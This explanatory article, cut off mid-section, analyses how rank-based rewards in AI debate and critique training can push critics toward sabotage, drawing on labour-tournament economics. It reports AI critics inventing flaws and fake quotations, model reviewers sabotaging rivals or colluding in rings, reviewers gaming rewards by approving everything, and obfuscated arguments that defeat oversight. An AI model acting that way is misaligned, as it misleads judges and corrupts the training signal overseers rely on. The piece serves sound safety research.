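# Do rank-based rewards in AI critique and debate lead to sabotage and spurious objections?

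## How AI critics and debaters are rewarded

Developers of large language models often train one model, the proposer, with the help of another, the critic, which looks for faults in the proposer's answers and states objections. A judge, who may be a person or a third model, reads what both wrote and gives the verdict that sets their rewards. Researchers call the process debate when the models argue against each other before the judge. In many of these schemes, the critic's reward rises when the proposer's falls. Firms that pay by rank put their staff in much the same position, and economists have long studied such pay because it rewards harming a colleague as well as doing better work.

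Some researchers expect rank-based rewards to lead to sabotage among AI critics and debaters. Others think a critic that argues only to win is useful even when it says false things, because the proposer has to learn to give answers that withstand its objections. A third group would reward critics only for objections that hold up. Much depends on the exact reward, and seemingly similar schemes can differ in important ways.

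### Why developers use critics

Assistants are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how well people can judge them. People can perform and demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third group, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. For these, they proposed that a second system point out the flaw, that a reply point out what is wrong with the objection, and so on until the disagreement is simple enough for a person to judge.

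In their example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had ended before this last reply, the judge would have chosen Alaska instead of Bali.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write comments on code. The researchers ran it over ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had marked "flawless", and asked a person to recheck those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found a problem that serious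 in 6% of cases. The two figures are not fully comparable, because CriticGPT had selected which answers were rechecked, but they suggest that human raters were missing many problems in ordinary training data.

Their contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes reviewing each piece of code. Human review at that pace does not scale to the work developers now want from models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and that qualities such as good prose or maintainable code have no automatic test. They expect current models to judge future ones during training. The judge would then be weaker than the model it judges, and the critic is meant to compensate for that.

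### From verdict to behaviour

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to reward a proposer and a critic. The proposer, called Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem and shows the working. The critic, Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A smaller model, whose weights stay fixed during training, reads the whole exchange and votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward, r, is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, for example, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

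In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response receives a reward. Over many problems, training adjusts the model's weights so that responses with higher rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely. Instructions in the prompt shape how the model behaves at first but have little effect after training. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, but under the 1 − r reward those critics ended up behaving just like the ones told to attack.

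Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at the end of training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the critic's part. The critic's false statements therefore matter only through their effect on the proposer. By contrast, people read CriticGPT's comments while deciding how to rate code, so an imaginary bug could mislead them directly.

### Five reward rules

In the game that Irving and colleagues first described, two agents each stated an answer and took turns arguing, and a human picked the winner. There was no separate critic. Kenton and colleagues also tried a version without the argument, in which the judge saw two solutions and chose one. The chosen solution received 1 and the other received 0.

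In *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), agents from a single pool fill every role. One agent proposes a solution, an agent reviews it for mistakes, and an agent then scores the solution in light of the review. The score s runs from 1 (the review found a fatal mistake) to 3 (the solution is correct and the review was unhelpful or wrong). The solver receives (s − 1)/2 and the reviewer receives (3 − s)/2, so a score of 2 gives each of them 1/2.

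*RLAC* (2025) adds a validator, a check outside the contest on whether an objection is true. The critic names one probable error, such as a wrong fact in a biography or a test that a program will fail. For biographies, the validator confirms that the fact appears in the text and compares it with Wikipedia. If the error is real, the critic receives 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

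Developers can also reward the critic for judging an answer accurately, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of mathematical proofs that lists the issues it finds and then grades the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and an expert's. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar side experiment with known answers, and a variant that rewarded the critic only if it led the judge to the correct verdict.

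| Reward rule | Proposer receives | Critic receives | Rank-based? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with shares | r, its share of the judge's votes | 1 − r | Yes | Kenton and colleagues |
| Better of two answers | 1 if chosen, 0 if not | No critic; the rival is another proposer | Yes | Irving and colleagues |
| Peers who answer and review | (s − 1)/2 | (3 − s)/2 | Yes, between each solution and its review | Xue and colleagues |
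| Pay per confirmed error | 0 if the validator confirms the error, otherwise 1 | 1 if the validator confirms the error, otherwise 0 | Yes, but the validator settles who wins | *RLAC* |
| Pay for a correct verdict | Does not affect the critic's pay | 1 minus the gap between its grade and the expert's | No | Shao and colleagues |

A reward is rank-based if it depends on doing better than a rival, so that it rises when the rival does worse. Whether rewarding a critic for each confirmed error fits this definition depends on how the developer rewards the proposer. In *RLAC* the two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic gains when the proposer fails, just as it would in a debate. However, a lookup or a test run determines whether the error is real, while a debate relies on the judge's impression. A developer could instead reward the critic for each confirmed error and reward the proposer on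 some other basis. The scheme would then no longer be constant-sum, meaning that one side's gain would no longer be the other's loss.

### Relative scoring without a rival

Relative scores are attractive because judges are better at comparing answers than at grading them individually. McAleese and colleagues found that human ratings were more consistent within a comparison than across separate comparisons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, found the same problem with model judges. As a model improves, its answers all score between, say, 0.8 and 0.9, and the random noise in the judge's scores is larger than the real differences between answers.

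Much ordinary training with a single model already resembles a contest. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes a group of answers by one model to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so an answer gets credit for scoring above the group's average. Zhang and colleagues go further and run the answers through a knockout tournament. *ArenaFlow* (2026), which builds on that work, converts the result into a reward of 1 − rank/(N − 1), where N is the number of answers and the best has rank 0. With four answers, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. After the same subtraction and division, they become roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however far ahead the winner was.

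This method formally rewards answers by rank, but the model has no way to harm a competing answer because it writes each one without seeing the others and has no say in how they score. An answer can rank higher only by being better or by looking better to the judge. Sabotage becomes possible if one answer can affect another's score. If a judge reads two answers side by side, for example, one might include a line that disparages whatever answer it is compared with, and agents that work on shared files could interfere with each other far more. When Kenton and colleagues had their judge choose between two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than it did with single solutions, but they did not closely examine how.

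### What can go wrong

People use "sabotage" loosely for several failures that have different causes and probably need different remedies.

The mildest kind of bad objection is the nitpick, a true but immaterial complaint that the critic presents as if it counted against the answer. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT correctly warns that a program's check on file locations is insecure, then objects that the program opens files only for reading. A spurious objection is worse, because it alleges a flaw that is absent or has no bearing on whether the answer is right. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, critics facing a deliberately weakened judge began inventing quotations from the proposer's solution.

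McAleese and colleagues rewarded CriticGPT based on people's ratings of its critiques. It gained nothing when the code's author did badly, but it still reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors rated these "fake problems" separately from nitpicks. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. A spurious objection is therefore not in itself a sign that the critic was trying to sabotage anyone.

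Sabotage, in the strict sense, lowers a rival's result, or how it is measured, without improving one's own work. A critic in a debate cannot edit the proposer's solution, so it can sabotage only the measurement. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) calls it "scapegoating" when agents give their opponents deliberately negative reviews to protect themselves. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference whose reviewers also submit papers, and gave those reviewers the option of scoring a competitor two levels below their honest opinion. Language-model reviewers with no allies took that option in 11% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the rules.

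Withheld help is harder to detect because the critic says nothing false. In one of their prompts, Kenton and colleagues instruct a critic that can find no error to direct the judge to the most doubtful part of the solution, and not to suggest that the solution is correct. This is defensible because the critic may have missed something, but the judge isn't told that the critic found no error, which is evidence that the solution is correct.

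Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and go easy on each other, so removing competition from a scheme creates its own problem. Xue and colleagues tested a version of their scheme without the separate scoring step. Reviewers voted on solutions directly and earned reward for agreeing with one another. The agents learned to approve everything, and their rewards rose towards the maximum while performance fell below that of the untrained model. In the simulated conference, reviewers who belonged to a small ring gave allies' papers the top score in at least 83% of the cases where they could.

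### Three conditions for a motive to sabotage

A critic has reason to attack good work when three things hold together:

1. Its reward rises when its rival does worse.
2. It can affect the rival's measured result.
3. A false claim costs it nothing.

Debate with shares can satisfy all three conditions. Suppose the proposer's answer is right. A critic that admits this will probably see all eight votes go to the proposer and receive 0. A critic that invents a flaw also receives 0 if the judge sees through it, but receives 0.25 if it wins two of the votes, so inventing a flaw never scores worse than admitting the answer is right. The only drawback is that an invented flaw can crowd out a real one under a tight word limit, and a correct answer has no real flaws to crowd out.

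Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who makes false claims loses, because an opponent exposes them. But the opponent needs a turn to reply. In the two-turn format, a solution followed by a critique, the critic has the last word, so only the judge can refute a false objection. Kenton and colleagues also ran a three-turn version in which the proposer responds to the critique.

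*RLAC* still gives the critic an incentive to want the proposer to fail, but it limits what the critic can gain from a false claim. An invented error earns nothing if the validator works correctly, and when the answer contains a real error, naming a false one forfeits the point for the real one. On a faultless answer, the critic scores 0 whatever it names, so it gains nothing by inventing a flaw but isn't penalized for it either.

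The proof critic of Shao and colleagues is the reverse case. Its grade becomes the proposer's reward, but its own reward does not rise when the proposer does badly. The first version of the critic's reward still did not penalize false claims. If an expert had graded a flawed proof 0.5, a critic that also gave it 0.5 earned full marks even if the gap it described did not exist. The critic could therefore have learned to invent flaws even though it had no rival to beat. Shao and colleagues saw this weakness and added a second model to check whether the listed issues were real.

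## Why pay by rank gives a motive for sabotage

Economists first studied pay by rank as a way to make people work harder, and added sabotage to the theory later. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) discussed why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. They suggested that the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone lower down who might win it, whatever the president does after getting the job.

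### A contest in which nobody can do harm

In Lazear and Rosen's model, two workers each choose how much effort to put in, described as investment in skill over a career. Each worker's output is effort plus luck. Whoever produces more receives the prize W₁ and the other receives W₂, whatever the margin. Let D be the prize spread, W₁ − W₂.

The first worker wins if a lead in effort, e₁ − e₂, outweighs any advantage that luck gives the second. Let G(x) be the probability that a lead of x is enough to win, and g(x) the rate at which this probability rises with x. If effort costs the worker C(e₁), the first worker's expected payoff is

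W₂ + D × G(e₁ − e₂) − C(e₁)

Each worker takes the other's effort as given and adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. If both have the same costs, they choose the same effort, so the lead is zero and

D × g(0) = C′(e)

The right-hand side is the marginal cost of effort. On the left, g(0) is the density at zero of the difference in luck. It measures how often the contest is so close that slightly more effort would decide it.

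Suppose the spread between the prizes is 10 and the density is 0.1. An extra tenth of a unit of output then raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.1, so a full unit of effort is worth about 1. If effort e costs e²/2, its marginal cost is e, and each worker chooses an effort of 1. The prizes affect this choice only through their spread, so prizes of 110 and 100 produce the same effort as prizes of 11 and 1.

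Each worker still wins half the time, just as if neither had tried, but the firm has their output. If a unit of output is worth 1 to the firm, an effort of 1 is also the efficient amount. The firm could get the same effort by paying 1 per unit of output, and Lazear and Rosen prove that the two kinds of pay are equally efficient whenever workers care only about their average earnings. Their case for rank is therefore mostly practical. It's often cheaper to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced. Developers ask judges to compare answers for much the same reason. Lazear and Rosen also show that a fixed standard can motivate workers as well as a rival can, and a worker who has to beat a fixed standard gains nothing by harming a colleague.

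The formula works only if luck plays a large enough part. With a density of 0.4, it would give an effort of 4, which costs 8 but gives only an even chance of an extra 10, worth 5 on average. A worker would do better to give up, so the two workers can't settle on that effort.

### Adding sabotage

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, considered what happens when workers can also harm each other. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, sets out the mathematics for two identical contestants. If s₂ is the amount of sabotage that the second worker directs at the first, the first worker's output is

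e₁ − s₂ + luck

and the second worker's output is e₂ − s₁ + luck. Subtracting one from the other shows that the first worker's lead, before luck, is

(e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂)

A unit of sabotage therefore improves a worker's chance of winning exactly as much as a unit of effort does. The worker will keep adding to both until each has the same marginal cost. If sabotage costs K(s), the symmetric equilibrium is

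D × g(0) = C′(e) = K′(s)

With the same spread and density as before, each worker's effort is still 1. If an amount s of sabotage costs the worker s², its marginal cost is 2s, so each worker chooses 0.5 and net output per worker falls from 1 to 0.5. If it costs only s²/4, the marginal cost is s/2, so each worker chooses 2 and net output per worker is −1, meaning the workers destroy more than they make.

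Neither worker gains when both sabotage, since each still wins half the time. Both would be better off if they could agree to stop, but a worker who stops alone is worse off. If sabotage costs s², that worker saves 0.25 but loses 0.5 in expected pay, because the chance of winning drops from 50% to about 45%.

Whether a wider spread helps or hurts depends on how cheap sabotage is:

| Prize spread | Effort | Sabotage at cost s² | Net output | Sabotage at cost s²/4 | Net output |
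|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

When sabotage is cheaper than effort, every increase in the spread adds more harm than work. When sabotage is more expensive, output rises with the spread, but workers' costs can exceed the value of what they produce. Suppose a unit of output is worth 1. At a spread of 10, each worker produces 0.5 and bears costs of 0.75. The best spread is about 3.3, a third of what it would be without sabotage. This illustrates Lazear's main result, that some compression of pay is efficient when rewards depend on comparisons between workers.

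A contest can also work well at low stakes but become destructive at higher ones. Suppose each unit of easy sabotage also reduces the saboteur's payoff by 1, perhaps because of the risk of getting caught. At a spread of 10, nobody sabotages and each worker produces 1. At 20, effort and sabotage are both 2, so net output is zero. At 30, net output is −1. Amegashie describes a two-stage model with a similar threshold. Below a certain prize, contestants only work, and above it, increasing the prize further increases only sabotage.

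These results depend on the shape of the cost function. In Amegashie's derivation, the cost depends only on the sum of effort and sabotage. The equilibrium therefore fixes only their total, and each unit of sabotage replaces a unit of work. In *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, Chen (2003) found a case in which sabotage doesn't vary with the prize. In their survey *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) say this happens only under very restrictive assumptions, and experiments with people mostly find more sabotage when the prize spread is wider.

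The basic model also assumes that the contestants are identical, know each other's costs and choose once, at the same time. AI models in training don't need to calculate their best strategy, because reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour by trial and error, provided that the model already sometimes writes responses that harm a rival.

The size of the spread between the winner's and loser's rewards may matter less for AI than for people. Training methods such as GRPO divide rewards by their standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, and a developer couldn't reduce sabotage by shrinking all the rewards by the same factor. The motive for sabotage would depend on how large the reward for beating a rival is relative to the model's other rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for false statements.

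### Whom to attack, and among how many

With only two contestants, each can sabotage only the other. Chen found that when there are more, the abler ones are attacked more, and the ablest may not have the best chance of promotion. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) explains the incentive in contests with at least three people and a single prize, where overtaking one rival is useful only if you also beat all the others.

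Suppose you must beat two rivals to win the prize. You beat the strong one 30% of the time and the weak one 90% of the time, and for simplicity the two results are independent. Sabotage that raises your chance of beating the strong rival by five percentage points raises your chance of winning the prize by 4.5 points, because you will probably beat the weak rival anyway. The same improvement against the weak rival raises it by only 1.5 points, because you will usually lose to the strong one.

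In Münster's model, the total damage to a contestant is the sum of what each rival inflicts. In the simplest version, contestants sabotage one another until all have the same chance of winning, however much they differ in ability. The most able may then decide not to enter, in which case the contest is certain to select somebody worse. Chen's model doesn't add up the damage in this way, and Münster points out that the contestant with the highest expected output in Chen's model isn't always the one sabotaged most.

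Whom contestants sabotage also depends on which ranks win prizes. If everyone except the last contestant wins, each contestant does best by making sure somebody else comes last, so the weakest are the natural targets. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, find that multiple prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker contestants and make it easier to identify the best.

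A larger field can weaken the motive for sabotage. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because harming one rival also helps all the others. In a contest between two people, the saboteur gets the entire benefit, but in a contest among a hundred, the saboteur makes all the effort and shares the benefit with 98 others. Working harder improves a contestant's position against everyone at once. Konrad's argument applies only to sabotage aimed at particular rivals, because a contestant who can harm all of them with a single act shares the benefit with nobody.

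Li and colleagues calculate the gain from sabotage in their simulated conference, where the reviewers are also authors. Pushing a competitor's paper below the acceptance line frees a place for one rejected paper, but the saboteur can't choose which. If 80 rejected papers are equally likely to get the place and the reviewer wrote one of them, the expected gain is 1/80 of an acceptance. If the reviewer belongs to a ring of five, each with one rejected paper, and cares equally about all five papers, the expected gain rises to 5/80 at the same risk. Alliances can therefore weaken the protection that a large field provides against sabotage.

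Repeated contests can also make sabotage more attractive. Li and colleagues simulated reviewers who always chose whatever would get them the most acceptances. These reviewers sabotaged competitors 10% of the time when every author could submit the same number of papers, and 61% of the time when an author's limit rose with past scores. Under the second rule, a low score also reduced how many papers the competitor could submit later.

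Language models in the same game behaved only partly as the theory predicts. Under equal limits, ring members running on a DeepSeek model sabotaged outsiders in 75% of cases, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. The researchers then told ring members to count only their own papers, which should have removed the additional motive. Their rate fell to 39%, still about three times that of the other reviewers. With a Qwen model, the rates were 26% for ring members and 15% for other reviewers. Simulated reviewers that only maximised their own acceptances showed no such gap. Something other than the reward, probably a tendency to favour their own group, made the language models harsher towards outsiders.

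### Agents that both answer and review

The economists' model fits AI agents best when each agent writes its own answers and also reviews its rivals'. Such an agent can raise its rank by writing a better answer, which corresponds to effort (e) in the model, or by marking down a rival's answer, which corresponds to sabotage (s).

A worker who sabotages a colleague spends time on it and risks dismissal. A language model, however, can write an unfair review in no more words than an honest one, and checking the work properly may well take longer. Unless the developer adds a penalty, this probably belongs with the cases in the table above where sabotage is easiest. The main limits are that a review can lower a score only so far and that whoever reads it may not believe it.

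The damage also differs from that in Lazear's model, where sabotage destroys real output. A hostile review lowers only an answer's measured score, and the harm comes later, when training makes good answers less common because they scored badly. If agents attack their strongest competitors most, as Chen and Münster predict, scores would fall most for the best answers, which are the ones training should reinforce.

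Konrad's argument is somewhat reassuring about large pools of agents, but only if a reviewer gains from a harsh review by moving up the overall ranking. In the scheme that Xue and colleagues tested, the reviewer keeps the whole gain from a low score, however many agents are in the pool. In a debate between one proposer and one critic, there is also no third agent to share the gain.

### Critics that only object

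In the 1890s John Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen whose job was to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders, as Chowdhury and Gürtler recount. A critic in a debate has a similar job, because it has no answer of its own to improve and can raise its reward only by lowering the proposer's.

That isn't necessarily bad. If a rival's cash register really was defective, the shopkeeper benefited from hearing about it. Chowdhury and Gürtler make the same point about politics, where exposing an opponent's lies is formally sabotage but informs voters and discourages lying. Similarly, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that critics are useful mainly because they help the judge withhold reward from bad answers it would have accepted after hearing only the proposer.

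Such a critic makes true and false objections for the same reason, to get the judge to reject an answer, and a larger reward for winning makes both more attractive. We therefore can't use Lazear's formula to predict how many of the objections will be false, which depends on how the judge responds to each kind.

Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct. The judge rejects a correct answer 10% of the time when the critic doesn't object and 30% of the time when the critic makes a false objection. It rejects a wrong answer 80% of the time when the critic makes a true objection. The critic earns one point for each rejection.

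| | Objects only to wrong answers | Always objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge rejects | 7 | 21 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 24 | 24 |
| Critic's reward | 31 | 45 |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 87 | 73 |

The critic earns 14 more points by always objecting, one for each additional mistake the judge makes. The judge in this example dismisses most false objections, but the critic still gains from making them as long as they raise the rejection rate at all.

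In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the critic receives the share of votes against the proposer. The example would give the same result under that rule if its percentages were average vote shares. Their critic changed in the direction the example predicts, conceding often early in training but rarely by the end.

The problem gets worse as the proposer improves, because there are fewer real errors to find and a critic that always objects earns a larger share of its points by misleading the judge. If 95 of the 100 answers are correct, an honest critic earns 13.5 points and one that always objects earns 32.5. Of those 32.5 points, 28.5 come from rejections of correct answers, compared with 21 of 45 in the original example.

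The critic benefits from objecting whether the answer is right or wrong, so it has no reason to hold back when it is unsure. Only the honest strategy requires the skill to recognise when an answer is right.

### What the example assumes about the judge

The most important figure is the rise from 10% to 30% after a false objection. If the judge checked everything itself and the rate stayed at 10%, the critic would gain nothing by inventing flaws. If false objections made the judge more confident in the answer, inventing them would lower the critic's score. For some judges, 30% may be too low. *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests that model judges probably just adopt the critic's opinion, even when instructed to verify the solution and treat both sides critically. If a judge always agreed with the critic, a critic that always objected would earn all 100 points, and only 30 of the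 judge's verdicts would be correct.

The example also assumes that the judge never learns to distrust the critic. Suppose the judge notices that the critic always objects and starts to discount its objections, rejecting only 15% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The critic's total falls to 28.5, less than it would earn by being honest with a judge that trusted it. But this gives the critic a reason to stay silent only if silence on one answer makes the judge trust it more on the next. The fixed judge in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues decided each case from a single exchange, so silence could not increase its trust in later cases, and objecting was still the critic's better choice on each answer.

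The proposer also doesn't get to reply. A good rebuttal might bring the 30% back down towards 10%, but a persuasive proposer could also convince the judge to reject a true objection.

Finally, the example compares a critic that always objects with an ideal one, but the alternative might be no critic at all. Suppose the judge, working alone, would reject half of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It would then reach 78 correct verdicts, compared with 73 when a critic always objects, so someone who relies on the verdicts would be better off with no critic than with this one.

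For training the proposer, however, what matters is how much more a correct answer earns than a wrong one. With the judge alone, a correct answer earns the proposer 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.5, a difference of 0.4. With the critic that always objects, they earn 0.7 and 0.2, a difference of 0.5. This critic therefore gives the proposer a stronger incentive to be right, even though it makes the verdicts less accurate.

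## The case for critics who argue only to win

Some supporters of rewarding critics only for winning accept less accurate verdicts in exchange for a better-trained proposer. Others hope for accurate verdicts too, because they expect honesty to be the winning strategy between skilled players.

### Why honesty might win

If lies are harder to tell than to refute, as Irving and colleagues claim, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible when the other does the same. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater gains by changing strategy alone.

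In one of their examples, the players debate how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Suppose the limit is 16. The right answer is six, but the proposer says seven. The rules require it to split its count between the numbers below 8, which contain four primes, and the numbers from 8 to 15, which contain two. To reach seven, it has to lie about at least one half. If it says four and three, the critic picks the second half and the proposer must split that again. After four splits, it is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime, and the judge checks it. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a debate about the first million numbers needs about 20 splits.

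The judge in this debate only has to add and to test one number. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Perfect play makes the proposer honest, but not necessarily the critic. If the proposer correctly answers six, a critic that has to attack one half will make a false objection and lose. In the original game, neither debater had to lie, because each chose its own answer and both could choose the same one. A critic that earns reward only when the judge rejects the answer doesn't have that choice. The hope that both debaters would be honest therefore carries over to the proposer but not to the critic.

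Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters for honesty. But nobody can define honesty precisely enough to reward it directly, so the two could collude on lies that fit together. A critic that gains whenever the proposer loses has no reason to collude. This is probably the best argument for a constant-sum reward, since the developer can use it without knowing the right answer.

### What the judge and the players must be able to do

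The judge has to get the last step right. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so if a proposer opens with a popular falsehood, the critic may not be able to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, choosing better judges or training them. But a vote won't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

The judge doesn't have to understand everything. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The critic names the first mistake, and the debate narrows to whether one statement follows from three others. A judge who doesn't know what the terms mean may still see that it follows. The critic can't then attack the three premises, because it has already said that the first mistake comes later. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether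 this would work with real people, or whether a player could slip in an invalid step that looks logical.

The players need to be about equally skilled, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute. Using one model for both roles makes them equal at the start of training, but the balance may not last. Two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then find that lying wins debates again. Real players also don't play perfectly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that even strong human debaters make mistakes, such as misreading the story they are arguing about.

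### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the debate about primes, the critic could always tell which half contained the lie. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. They had people debate questions, many of them about physics, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this tactic, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute.

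They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest proposer says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both players know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. A critic that picks a range at random will probably pick one where the claim is true.

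Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to reject that particular trick, but the researchers could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. If an argument has a hundred steps and one is wrong, a critic that can only guess which one has a 1% chance of finding the error.

A dishonest critic can exploit the same difficulty by insisting that a long, correct argument must contain a mistake, without saying where. The judge sees much the same thing whether or not the argument is flawed: a complicated argument, a dispute over whether it contains a flaw, and steps that nearly always turn out to be right when checked. Obfuscation can therefore protect wrong answers and also help spurious objections succeed.

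Shorter arguments may not be possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's reasoning may be short in a form that another AI can check, but far too long to write out in a form that a person can check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest player can win with a realistic amount of computation, whereas the original theory assumed an almost unlimited amount. However, the players have to write out the whole argument for a person to check. For a program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

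### A critic that gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate avoids writing everything out. The critic no longer has to find the mistake. Instead, it estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The proposer breaks its argument into a few smaller claims.
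3. The critic gives probabilities for those claims.
4. The proposer picks one claim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that claim down in turn.
5. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one.

If the proposer labels a probability "too low", its reward is 1 minus the probability when the claim is true and minus the probability when the claim is false. Labeling it "too high" reverses the signs. The critic's reward is the negative of the proposer's. Before the last round, the protocol scores the critic's earlier probabilities against its later ones, so the critic loses points for inconsistent estimates.

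Suppose an argument has ten claims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. The critic gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the proposer picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of earning 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. That averages to zero, so the proposer gains nothing by hiding the mistake, even though the critic never finds it.

Unfounded doubt is also penalized. If all ten claims are true and the critic gives each a 50% chance, the proposer says "too low" and takes half a point from the critic. One side still gains what the other loses, but a critic can no longer cast doubt on a good answer without penalty.

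The proof requires arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number, ρ. If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 claims that must all be true has a ρ of 100, and the critic can defeat it by raising slight doubt about each claim. The protocol then rejects the argument even if it is correct, which they consider the safer mistake.

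Even when the argument is stable, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of smaller claims. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, an honest proposer can count on an average of only 1/4,096 of a point against the most hostile critic, while up to a whole point is at stake in the last round. Such a small advantage might be hard to detect in training. The proof also allows the critic's computation to grow exponentially with the number of claims at each level, so the proposer can present only a few at a time. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.

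### The critic as defence lawyer

Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest. In their blog post, they compare it to a highly motivated defence lawyer who makes the strongest case against the proposer's answer, whether or not the answer is right. They would still regard the debate as working correctly if the critic lied, because the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer after training.

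Supporters of critics that argue only to win suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find ways to fool that judge. A critic that trains alongside the proposer can learn to expose new tricks as they appear. In preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. A proposer that expects a determined attack also has a reason to show its working and close gaps that a friendlier reviewer might overlook.

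This argument holds only if false criticism doesn't lead the judge to reject too many correct answers. In the earlier example, a critic that always objected raised the rejection rate from 50% to 80% for wrong answers and from 10% to 30% for correct ones. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject 40% of correct answers, with the rate for wrong answers still at 80%, the proposer's incentive to be right would be no stronger than with the judge alone. If the judge rejected more than 80% of correct answers, the proposer would earn more by being wrong.

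The effect of false objections on the proposer also depends on which correct answers they lead the judge to reject. If these are mainly solutions that skip steps, the proposer learns to explain itself better, but it may stop using unusual methods, even when they are right, if those are the main target.

The comparison with a lawyer is imperfect because a lawyer may argue for a guilty client but may not fabricate evidence. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their critics fell short of the ideal. The critics pointed out real mistakes, but they also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the answer.

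### The advantage of speaking last

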